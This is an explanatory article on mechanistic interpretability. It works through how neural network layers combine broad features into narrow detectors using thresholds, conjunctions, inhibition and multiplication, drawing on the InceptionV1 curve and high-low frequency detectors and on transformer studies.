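# How neural networks build specific features from broad ones

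## What makes a feature coarse, specific or sparse?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. The network starts with random settings, and training adjusts them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are good, so nobody specifies what each neuron should respond to. Researchers who examine trained networks nonetheless find neurons that respond to something recognisable. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neurons that feed it respond to wheels and to windows, which are not particular to cars, since bicycles have wheels and houses have windows.

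Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and activations. A typical question is how a network combines features for wheels and windows into a feature for cars. The words "specific", "broad" and "sparse" each have several meanings in this discussion, and a feature can fit one meaning of a word without fitting the others.

### Neurons, layers and directions

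A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more constant, the bias. If the total is positive the neuron passes it on, and if not it outputs zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Swapping the inputs gives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. The positive weight excites the neuron, the negative weight inhibits it, and the bias sets a threshold, so the output is above zero only when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5.

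A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs with different weights. Their outputs on one input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 numbers, which you can picture as an arrow in 500-dimensional space.

A feature usually means a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or the fact that a text is in French. The simplest way for a layer to represent a feature is with one dedicated neuron. More generally, a feature can correspond to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many neurons. The dot product of the direction and the activation vector measures how strongly the feature is present. It is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that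 this format suits neural networks because a neuron in the next layer computes such a dot product before its bias and ReLU, so it can pick out the feature in a single step.

Directions matter because individual neurons can be misleading. Suppose that, in two coordinates of an activation vector that can take negative values, feature A lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along (0.8, −0.6). At strength 5, A alone gives activations of (3, 4) and B alone gives (4, −3). The first coordinate is large in both cases, so studied alone it would seem to respond to two different things. The dot product with A's direction is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 when A is present and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 when B is present, so it detects A without responding to B.

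A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. As the arithmetic above shows, rotating the features away from the neurons is enough to cause this mixing. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with this point. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, also causes mixing.

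### Image networks and language models

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each neuron receives input from a small window of the layer below, such as 5 by 5 positions, and the network applies the same weights at every position. A curve detector therefore responds to a curve anywhere in the image. Each layer builds on the ones before it. In InceptionV1, early layers contain edge and curve detectors, and later layers contain detectors for wheels, floppy ears and dog heads.

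Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. That vector then passes through the layers. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running total is called the residual stream.

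Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: for each position a head computes a set of weights over the available positions and adds in a correspondingly weighted mixture of what it finds there. MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the residual vector h by a matrix that expands it to a much longer list of numbers, applies a threshold function to each of them, and multiplies by another matrix that brings the result back to the original length:

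MLP(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The neurons of a transformer are the entries of that longer list. ReLU acts on each entry separately, which makes individual neurons special among all possible directions. The residual stream has no such step, so we have little reason to expect a feature to line up with any one of its coordinates. Many newer models replace the plain ReLU. Llama 3, for example, uses a gated version in which one weighted sum multiplies another, so the simple neuron described above only approximates the neurons in those models.

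### Three scales that people run together

The word "specific" often refers to the shape of a tuning curve, which plots a unit's response against a quantity that the experimenter varies. Tuning curves come from neuroscience, where an experimenter might play tones of different pitch to an animal and record how fast a nerve cell fires at each one. Olah and colleagues did something similar with the curve detectors of InceptionV1 by rotating images that made one detector fire. As the images rotated, that detector's response gradually faded and the detector for the neighbouring orientation began to fire. Each detector is narrowly tuned for orientation, and together the family covers all 360 degrees.

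A unit has a separate tuning curve for each quantity that can be varied, and these curves can have very different widths, so calling a unit "broadly tuned" is incomplete without naming the quantity. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, for example, respond to synthetic curves on a range of backgrounds. The network also contains what Olah and colleagues believe to be a pose-invariant dog-head detector, which responds whether the dog faces left or right. Its tuning is broad for viewing angle and narrow for the kind of object.

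How narrowly a unit is tuned is separate from how often it is active and from how general its concept is, in the sense that "animal" is more general than "dog" and "dog" is more general than "beagle". For example, a narrowly tuned curve detector represents a rather general concept and fires on many photographs, because curves at a given angle appear on cups, tyres and ears.

A feature can be both frequent and precise. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million latents from five models and identifies those that respond to a single vocabulary item and its variants. (Latents are the units of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions.) A latent for "the" is active several times in an ordinary paragraph, even though it responds only to that word and its variants.

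A feature can also be both rare and vague. For example, a unit in a language model might respond, with no clear boundary, to anything loosely related to religious ceremony, such as weddings, incense, solemn processions or coronations. In a dataset made up mostly of computer code, it might fire on only a few tokens in a million. If specificity were measured by how rarely a unit fires, this one would rank among the most specific in the model.

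Neurons in the brain can also be broadly tuned but sparsely active. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) recorded from the auditory cortex of awake rats while playing tones, sweeps, noise and natural sounds. Neurons in that area have fairly broad frequency tuning, yet fewer than 5% fired at a high rate at any instant. Half of the neurons showed no change for any sound in the test, and the others responded at different moments, some at the onset of the tone and some only after it had stopped. The recording method could isolate silent cells as well as active ones, whereas conventional electrodes bias the sample toward cells that are already firing.

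### Sparse units and sparse codes

"Sparse" means active on few occasions, and it has two senses. A unit is sparse if it is active on few inputs. A code, meaning the joint activity of a whole set of units, is sparse if few of the units are active on any one input. Neuroscientists speak of lifetime sparseness and population sparseness, and they often compute both with the same formula. *Parallel processing by distinct classes of principal neurons in the olfactory cortex*, a study of the sense of smell, applies it in this form:

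S = (1 − (mean of r)² / mean of r²) / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparseness, the r's are the responses of one cell to n odours, and for population sparseness they are the responses of n cells to one odour. The formula reduces to S = (n − k)/(n − 1) when a cell responds equally to k of the n odours and not at all to the rest. With ten odours, a cell that responds to one scores 1, one that responds to five scores about 0.56, and one that responds to all ten scores 0.

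The two kinds of sparseness can be compared on a grid with 100 inputs as rows and 100 units as columns, where a cell is filled if the unit is active on that input. If every unit fires only on input 7, each unit is as sparse as it can be without being silent, but the code for input 7 is completely dense. If unit 1 fires on every input and the other 99 units never fire, the code for each input is sparse, but unit 1 is always on. Both grids have 100 of their 10,000 cells filled, so an average activity of 1% doesn't distinguish them from each other, or from the arrangement people usually have in mind, in which the filled cells are scattered so that no row or column has many.

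Real systems may not reach these extremes, but the two measures still diverge. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, which computed both for 256 simulated visual cells and 1,000 image patches, reports that they were surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes. In machine learning, Shi and colleagues write p for the probability that a given feature is nonzero and k for the maximum number of features that can be nonzero on the same input. With 10,000 features and p = 0.001, an input has ten active features on average, but only a cap such as k guarantees that no input has hundreds.

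A code of features can also be sparse when the activation vector is not. In the two-coordinate example, only feature A was present, but both coordinates were nonzero. Similarly, every coordinate of a transformer's residual stream can be nonzero while only a few features are active.

### Conjunction, disjunction and composition

A unit that computes a conjunction (logical AND) responds only when two or more conditions hold together. The car neuron in InceptionV1 comes close to this, since its weights favour wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. A unit that computes a disjunction (logical OR) responds when any one of several conditions holds. InceptionV1's dog-head detector uses a disjunction to respond to heads in different poses. Over several layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways, and a later neuron responds to either.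 Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

A conjunction is never broader than any of its parts, because an input must satisfy all of them, while a disjunction is never narrower than any of its parts. Composition means building features in later layers out of features in earlier ones, and it normally uses both operations. For example, a dog-head feature should require a snout and fur in the right arrangement (a conjunction) but respond whichever way the dog is facing (a disjunction).

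Olah and colleagues distinguish a useful general detector from a neuron that responds to unrelated things by whether the cases share one underlying property. The dog-head neuron responds to left-facing or right-facing heads, while the polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts or cat legs. Both are disjunctions, so logical form alone does not separate them. Whether the cases share a property is partly a judgement about the world outside the network.

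### Specific compared with what?

All of these measures depend on which inputs someone chose. On the olfactory score, a cell that responds to one of ten odours gets 1, the maximum. If ninety more odours are tested and the cell responds just as strongly to 49 of them, its score falls to about 0.51, although the cell hasn't changed. Similarly, a unit that responds to fur is fairly specific across photographs in general but useless for telling dog pictures apart. The cut-off for "active" matters too. The 5% that Hromádka and colleagues report uses a threshold of 20 spikes per second, which they describe as arbitrary. When they counted any statistically detectable increase, the share was about 10%.

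So a claim that a unit responds to X "and to little else" applies only to a stated range of inputs and a stated threshold. Olah and colleagues have their strongest evidence for curve detectors, but even there they write that their arguments do not fully exclude some rare second kind of stimulus that also makes these neurons fire.

Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which does not fit what they were finding. Requiring features to be understandable to humans would exclude a chemical regularity that AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, had learned but chemists had not yet discovered. They provisionally defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition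 is slightly circular. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, uses the word for units of representation that cannot be split into simpler factors. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict a concept and to causally affect what the model does with it.

Researchers disagree even about what kind of object a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they use the word for single neurons, directions, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and nodes of a circuit, and attributes this to a real dispute about the right level of analysis. Directions are the most common choice, but Barez and colleagues list several representations that do not fit the picture of one feature per direction. They treat that picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

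These choices can change how a particular unit is classified. If a feature is something that cannot be split further, the dog-head neuron combines at least two features, because InceptionV1 computes left-facing and right-facing heads separately before joining them. If a feature is something that large networks reliably have a neuron for, the same neuron represents a single, quite specific feature, provided that large vision networks reliably have a neuron for dog heads in any pose.

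## How can a layer turn broad inputs into a narrow detector?

A layer has only a few operations for building a car detector from wheel and window detectors. The arithmetic is simple enough to work through by hand, including the cases where the result is wrong.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose a unit responds to motion with strength cos θ, where θ is the angle between the direction of motion and the unit's preferred direction. The strength is 1 at a perfect match, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. A neuron that computes ReLU(cos θ) fires for any direction within 90 degrees of the preferred one, which is half of all directions. With a bias of −0.8, it computes ReLU(cos θ − 0.8), which is positive only where cos θ exceeds 0.8, or within about 37 degrees of the preferred direction.

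The subtraction also lowers the peak from 1 to 0.2. Multiplying the weight and the bias by 5 restores it. ReLU(5 cos θ − 4) reaches 1 at a perfect match and falls to half its height at about 26 degrees, whereas the plain cosine falls to half at 60 degrees. The larger weight also amplifies noise, so an error of 0.1 in the input now changes the output by 0.5.

The weights determine the neuron's preferred direction. If the layer below supplies only two broad signals, cos θ and sin θ, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 produce 0.6 cos θ + 0.8 sin θ, which equals cos(θ − 53°). Other weights produce other preferred directions, so a layer can cover the whole circle with narrow detectors that all use the same two broad inputs.

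The width of such a detector depends on the size of its input. If the input doubles to 2 cos θ, the same bias of −0.8 lets the neuron fire at any angle within 66 degrees, and if the input shrinks to 0.75 cos θ, the neuron never fires. Neuroscientists have proposed a similar threshold effect for cells in the visual cortex. The responses of InceptionV1's curve detectors fade gradually, which is a gentler narrowing. *Curve Detectors* reports that these detectors fire at about 10% of positions in an image.

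### Requiring two things at once

Take two inputs that are each either 0 or 1, such as "wheel below" and "window above". The neuron

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, because the sum inside is −1 with neither, 0 with one and 1 with both. For three inputs the bias becomes −2, and for n inputs it becomes −(n − 1).

A layer cannot compute a logical AND without a nonlinearity such as the ReLU. Any weighted sum of two inputs with a bias has the form f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so f(1,1) + f(0,0) and f(1,0) + f(0,1) both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. For a logical AND, the first total is 1 and the second is 0, so no choice of weights and bias works. Stacking more linear layers doesn't help, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. But the weighted sum can give the case with both inputs a higher value than the other three cases, and with a suitable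 bias, the ReLU then sets those three to zero.

The same identity limits what one ReLU neuron can compute. An exclusive OR, which is on when exactly one input is on, would need f(1,0) and f(0,1) to be positive while f(0,0) and f(1,1) were zero or negative, which the identity rules out. One neuron also cannot give the same output in every case where an ordinary OR is on. If f(1,0) and f(0,1) both equal 1 and f(0,0) is at most 0, then f(1,1) is at least 2, so the neuron responds at least twice as strongly when both inputs are on. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) proves both limits for two or more inputs and gives the formula ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)), which computes OR with two ReLUs in sequence.

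Changing only a neuron's bias can turn it from an OR into an AND, or into something in between. Fontana (2021), in *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons*, gives an example with two weights of 1, where a bias of −0.9 produces an OR and a bias of −1.8 produces an AND. With five on-off inputs, each with a weight of 1, a neuron fires on 1 of the 32 possible patterns if it needs all five inputs, on 16 if it needs at least three, and on 31 if it needs only one.

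Dedicating a neuron to each conjunction of two features would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from the same ReLU formula and construct layers in which many conjunctions share neurons.

### Ruling out the near miss

Buses also have wheels below and windows above. Suppose the layer below contains a unit x₃ for a long row of identical windows. A car neuron can then give it a negative weight:

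ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)

The output is 1 for a car and 0 for a bus, because of the inhibition from x₃.

Inhibition can also narrow a tuning curve, and unlike with a fixed threshold, the width doesn't depend on the strength of the stimulus. Suppose a neuron receives ReLU(cos θ) with weight 1, and also receives input with weight −0.5 from each of two similar units that prefer directions 60 degrees to the left and right. Its total input reaches zero at 60 degrees instead of 90. Doubling the strength of the stimulus doubles every term, so the total still reaches zero at 60 degrees, whereas the same doubling widened the detector with a bias of −0.8 from 37 degrees to 66.

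A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its summed input is below zero, so a negative weight matters only on inputs that would otherwise make the neuron fire. An image that drives the sum as low as possible is therefore a poor guide to what the negative weights are for. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) instead uses images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time, on which the unit would wrongly fire if it had no negative weights.

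Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that the usual account, in which a network builds a rabbit detector from legs, ears and eyes, leaves out negative weights, which make up about half the weights in a typical network. They tested their alternative, that inhibition enables selectivity, by disabling inhibitory connections, but their conference abstract gives no figures for the effect.

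A layer can even build a narrow detector using only negative weights. ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 only when both inputs are absent. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) finds this pattern in small networks trained on logical formulas, but with biases that are usually smaller than the formula requires. With a bias of 0.7, the neuron would still output 0 whenever either input is on, but would output 0.7 when both are off.

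### Accepting the variants

Conjunctions and inhibition make a detector narrower, but the dog-head detector also has to accept both poses. Adding up the outputs of the two single-pose detectors achieves this, and the order of the steps matters. Write the target as

(snout left AND fur right) OR (snout right AND fur left)

A network that pools over position before combining parts, so that it detects a snout on either side and fur on either side, also accepts a snout and fur that are both on the left. With two positions, it accepts four combinations, of which two are correct. With ten positions, it accepts a hundred, of which ten are correct. InceptionV1 avoids this problem by combining the parts within each of its two pathways before joining the pathways.

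One weakness of pooling is that small false responses add up. If a neuron sums 20 variant detectors with a weight of 1 each, and every detector responds at 0.05 to an irrelevant image, the total is 1.0, the same as for one genuine match. A negative bias in the variant detectors removes these small responses before the sum.

### When the inputs are not 0 or 1

Hänni and colleagues note that their results cover only features that are strictly on or off. In trained networks the activations are graded, so the AND neuron can respond too weakly when both features are present and fire when only one is. A fairly clear wheel and a fairly clear window, with inputs of 0.6 each, produce an output of only 0.2. A single input of 2.0 gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, the same output as a genuine conjunction, so an unusually prominent wheel can activate the car neuron without a window.

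An AND neuron tolerates small errors in its inputs, but it tolerates less error the more conditions it checks. Suppose each input is within ε of its true value of 0 or 1. A neuron that checks two conditions outputs at least 1 − 2ε when both hold and at most 2ε when one of them fails. At ε = 0.1, that means at least 0.8 in the first case and at most 0.2 in the second, which a later layer can easily tell apart. At ε = 0.25, both cases can give 0.5. With n conditions, this overlap begins at ε = 1/(2n), so a neuron that checks five conditions needs inputs accurate to better than 0.1. According to Hänni and colleagues, features that a weighted sum recovers to within a small error on every input can be combined into ANDs and ORs, but if a threshold can only just separate "present" from "absent", there may be no MLP layer that makes the features' conjunction separable.

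A network can reduce this problem by capping its inputs first. For any x of zero or more, x − ReLU(x − 1) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, so a wheel input of strength 2.0 would count as 1.0. The cap requires extra neurons in an earlier layer.

Even with a cap, a ReLU discards information. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) considers inputs that express evidence as log-odds, where a negative number is evidence against a condition. A ReLU turns both weak and overwhelming evidence against the condition into 0, so two ReLU neurons cannot accurately reproduce the AND or OR of probabilities.

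### Multiplying instead of thresholding

For inputs of 0 or 1, the product x₁x₂ is also an exact AND, and it behaves differently on everything else.

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A strong input can no longer activate the unit by itself, because the product is zero when the other input is zero. But two negative inputs now produce a positive output, and a strong input can make up for a weak one.

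Each unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the same input, w·x and v·x, and multiplies them. Expanding the brackets gives a sum over pairs of inputs, with a fixed coefficient for each pair, so you can tell from the weights alone which inputs combine to produce an output. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) contrasts this with an ordinary ReLU layer, which effectively multiplies each weighted sum by 1 or 0 depending on its sign. You can't tell which inputs combine in a ReLU layer without computing those sums. However, because a bilinear layer only combines inputs in pairs, its output can't equal a three-way AND, which one ReLU neuron computes with a bias of −2.

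Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this property to find a conjunction in the weights of a small six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One output feature, which they call "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the probability of words such as "good" and "nice". They listed the input pairs that contribute most to it. Features that promote negative words interact strongly with negation features, but neither group interacts noticeably with itself, so both have to be present, as in an AND.

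The geometry matches the algebra of a product, which can be written as a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only x₁ is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. Pearce and colleagues found the same structure in the trained weights, with one large positive term (coefficient 0.62) and one large negative term (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both about equally. An approximation that kept only these two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 at large values. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that a trained layer can build a conjunction this way, but not how common such circuits are.

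The gated units of newer language models mix multiplication and thresholding. In the SwiGLU version, one of the two sums (the "gate") goes through a smooth relative of ReLU, called Swish, before it multiplies the other (the "input"):

output = Swish(gate) × input

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives this definition and lists OLMo and Llama among the models that use it. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Swish is close to zero for strongly negative sums, so a strongly negative gate sum keeps the unit's output near zero whatever the input is. The output can be positive or negative because the input sum can be either.

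*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose gate detects contexts involving negation and whose input weights detect the concept of positive or negative polarity. Their product is large and positive on text such as code that compares signed numbers, where the activation reaches 2.76. The neuron also has large negative activations, down to −4.53, on passages with time expressions such as "until". A positive activation is therefore fairly specific, but a large activation of unknown sign could come from either of these unrelated kinds of text.

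### Matching across positions

Attention heads multiply too, but across two positions in the text. For each pair of positions, a head takes the dot product of a query vector, which it computes from the residual stream where information will arrive, and a key vector, which it computes from the residual stream where information might come from. If the residual stream at each place is a sum of features, this score expands into

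score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, bⱼ the strength of feature j at the key position, and Mᵢⱼ a number fixed by the head's weights. Each term needs both a feature here and a matching feature there. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find that high scores arise when query and key features line up within a small number of shared dimensions.

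*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced such matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The model was given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at the word "Aunt", and it predicted "Sally" as the next word. At the first "Sally", attention heads match a broad feature for first names with a broad feature for titles that precede names, and so copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the later "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

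A function called softmax then turns the scores for all available positions into weights that add up to 1. With scores of 3, 0 and 0, the matching position receives about 91% of the weight, but if a second position also scores 3, the first position's weight drops to about 49%. If all three scores are equal, each position receives a third of the weight, even if none of them matched. An attention head is therefore specific only relative to the other positions in the text. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet automatically identify which competing positions matter.

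### Missed cases and false alarms

Setting a threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. Suppose the target occurs in 1% of inputs, and a neuron's weighted sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when the target is absent and 2 when it is present.

| Threshold | Targets missed | False alarms among other inputs | Firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
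| 1 | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.13% | 54% |

The halfway threshold gives the same error rate for inputs with and without the target, but 95% of the neuron's firings are false alarms because inputs without the target are 99 times as common. Raising the threshold to 3 makes about half of the firings correct, but the neuron then misses 84% of the targets. When a feature is rare and the evidence is this weak, no threshold gives a good result.

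A network gains both precision and coverage by combining several broad signals before it applies a threshold. If a neuron adds up four independent signals of the same quality, the gap between the target and non-target averages quadruples while the standard deviation only doubles, so the averages are now four standard deviations apart. A threshold three standard deviations above the non-target average misses 16% of targets, and 86% of the firings are correct.

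Fontana argues that a low threshold over many small contributions also makes networks easier to fool, because an attacker can slightly change many inputs at once and push a neuron over its threshold. He tested measures that favour AND-like neurons on a four-layer network for handwritten digits. At a perturbation size of 0.1, accuracy under one standard attack rose from 29% to 89%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by one percentage point. The measures also altered the activation function and the training procedure, so the change in threshold may not be the only cause of the gain.

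### How often the combined detector fires

If two conditions are independent and each holds on 10% of inputs, both hold on 1%. Three such conditions all hold on 0.1% of inputs, and six on one input in a million. Combining a few common features can therefore produce a very rare one.

Features in real data are seldom independent. For two conditions that each hold with probability p and have correlation r, the probability that both hold is

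p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the two conditions occur together 5.5% of the time, more than five times the rate for independent conditions. At r = 1 the rate is 10%, and the conjunction is no narrower than either condition alone. At the most negative possible correlation, about −0.11, the two never occur together and the neuron never fires.

Correlation between two features makes a detector for their conjunction fire more often, but that correlation is often what makes the detector useful. Suppose wheels appear in 10% of images and windows in 20%. Cars appear in 4% of images and always have both, and in the remaining images wheels and windows are independent. Wheels then occur in 6.25% of the images without cars and windows in 16.7%, so they coincide by accident in 1% of all images. A neuron that detects the conjunction fires on 5% of images, compared with the 2% that independence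 would predict, and 80% of those images contain a car. If the neuron also requires the wheels to be below the windows, and every car but only a quarter of the accidental pairs meet that requirement, it fires on 4.25% of images, and 94% of those contain a car.

Correlated inputs also make the threshold easier to place. Fontana points out that when a neuron's inputs tend to occur together, their weighted sum is usually either very high or very low. He compares this with a scrambled dataset, in which each input takes each value as often as before, but independently of the other inputs. There the sums bunch in the middle, so a small change in the bias would switch the neuron on or off for many examples.

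## What has been found in image networks?

The most detailed evidence that trained networks use these operations comes from Circuits, a series of articles that a team at OpenAI published in 2020 and 2021, beginning with the essay by Olah and colleagues. The team read the weights of InceptionV1 directly, one neuron at a time. That network dates from 2014, and researchers now mostly study transformers, with tools that replace neurons with learned directions. But Circuits is still one of the few projects that have traced a detector all the way up from the pixels.

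Olah (2020) explains in the conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* why his team studied neurons before the connections between them. Weights in the first layer multiply pixels, so you can display them as a picture. A weight in a later layer connects two neurons, so it means little until you know what both respond to.

### Ten neurons for curves

The team focused mainly on ten neurons in the fifth layer, each of which responds to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels at a different orientation. The team first used feature visualization, a method that starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that one neuron fires more. The resulting images were curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's output, so the method gives causal evidence, though only about the neuron's strongest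 responses.

Photographs cover the rest of the range, but they can mislead. Many of the photographs that activated one of the ten neurons most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. A neuron's total before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so the team could split it into the contributions of the neurons in the layer below. Those contributions came from the curves in the photographs.

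A member of the team then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. Strong firing reliably meant a curve, but the neuron fires weakly far more often. When the team weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and it did find faint curves in many images labelled as having none. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the same people's interpretation of the same neuron.

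Researchers used drawn images to vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised a curve detector's response to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. They responded somewhat to straight edges and corners, and more strongly as the researchers rounded a corner into an arc. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations.

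### From edges to curves

The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of colour-contrast units and Gabor filters. Each Gabor filter responds to a short edge at one angle with a particular side dark. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how the next layers use these units. Some neurons in the second layer have positive weights from a filter and from its light-dark reverse, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. This disjunction broadens the tuning for contrast but keeps it narrow for angle. The third layer contains line detectors and tiny curve detectors, the fourth contains early curve detectors, and the fifth contains the ten full curve detectors.

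A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full one, with one weight for each relative position. If the two detectors respond best to similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc of the same shape as the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. Short pieces of curve that lie along the arc, each roughly tangent to it, therefore excite the full detector. If the early detector responds best to the opposite orientation, its weights are negative all along the arc. When the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are larger at the end of the arc where the curve's orientation is closer to the one the early detector responds to.

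A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the grid covers five positions along the arc, a matching piece of curve adds 1 at each position, an opposing piece subtracts 1, and the bias is −3. A complete arc gives 5 − 3 = 2. A straight edge that fits the arc at only two positions gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron does not fire. A busy texture with four matching pieces and three opposing ones gives 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, but would give 1 without the negative weights. The neuron computes a loose conjunction over positions, since it needs most of the arc to be present, and inhibition stops it from firing on textures that mix matching and opposing pieces.

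The early detectors in the fourth layer also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The full detectors don't, as you would expect if opposing orientations inhibit them. The measured weights between the two layers are approximate, because the connection consists of two steps with a ReLU in between, and the team multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU.

To check their whole explanation of curve detectors, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial ones by hand in *Curve Circuits*. They showed the same drawn curves to the artificial and trained neurons, which responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the series in the Alignment Newsletter, puts the size at around 50,000 parameters and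 says the person who set them did not look at the trained weights. He adds that, unlike the original, the artificial version was not robust to colours and textures.

Combining line detectors is enough to detect plain drawn curves, but the trained neurons do more than that. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Explaining the ten detectors was feasible because they use almost the same circuit in rotated copies. Shah estimates that this cuts the amount to explain about 50-fold.

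### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less obvious feature than curves, one that nobody on the team had expected. Fifteen neurons in the fourth layer each respond to an image region with fine detail on one side and smooth or blurry content on the other, such as the lattice of a microphone in front of an out-of-focus background. The team drew patterns of this kind, rotated them and varied the ratio between the frequencies on the two sides. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

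Most of the strong inputs to the fifteen neurons come from the same two groups, one that responds to fine patterns in general and one that responds to coarse patterns in general. The team confirmed this by splitting the table of weights mathematically into two components and testing each on drawn textures. Both responded to frequency and mostly ignored orientation. Since the inputs carry almost no information about orientation, the neurons become quite specific for it purely through where the weights lie.

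A neuron that prefers fine detail on the left and coarse detail on the right has a positive weight for the fine signal on the left and a negative one on the right, with the reverse for the coarse signal. If the weights are 1 and −1, the preferred image gives 1 + 1 = 2 and its mirror image gives −2. A uniform texture, fine or coarse, gives 1 − 1 = 0. Fine texture on the left with nothing recognisable on the right gives 1, so a bias of −1 would make the neuron fire only when both sides match. The team's figures for the real weights are nearly symmetric in this way. However, the team dropped the intervening ReLUs to trace influences back over two layers, and it acknowledges that this is not a great approximation.

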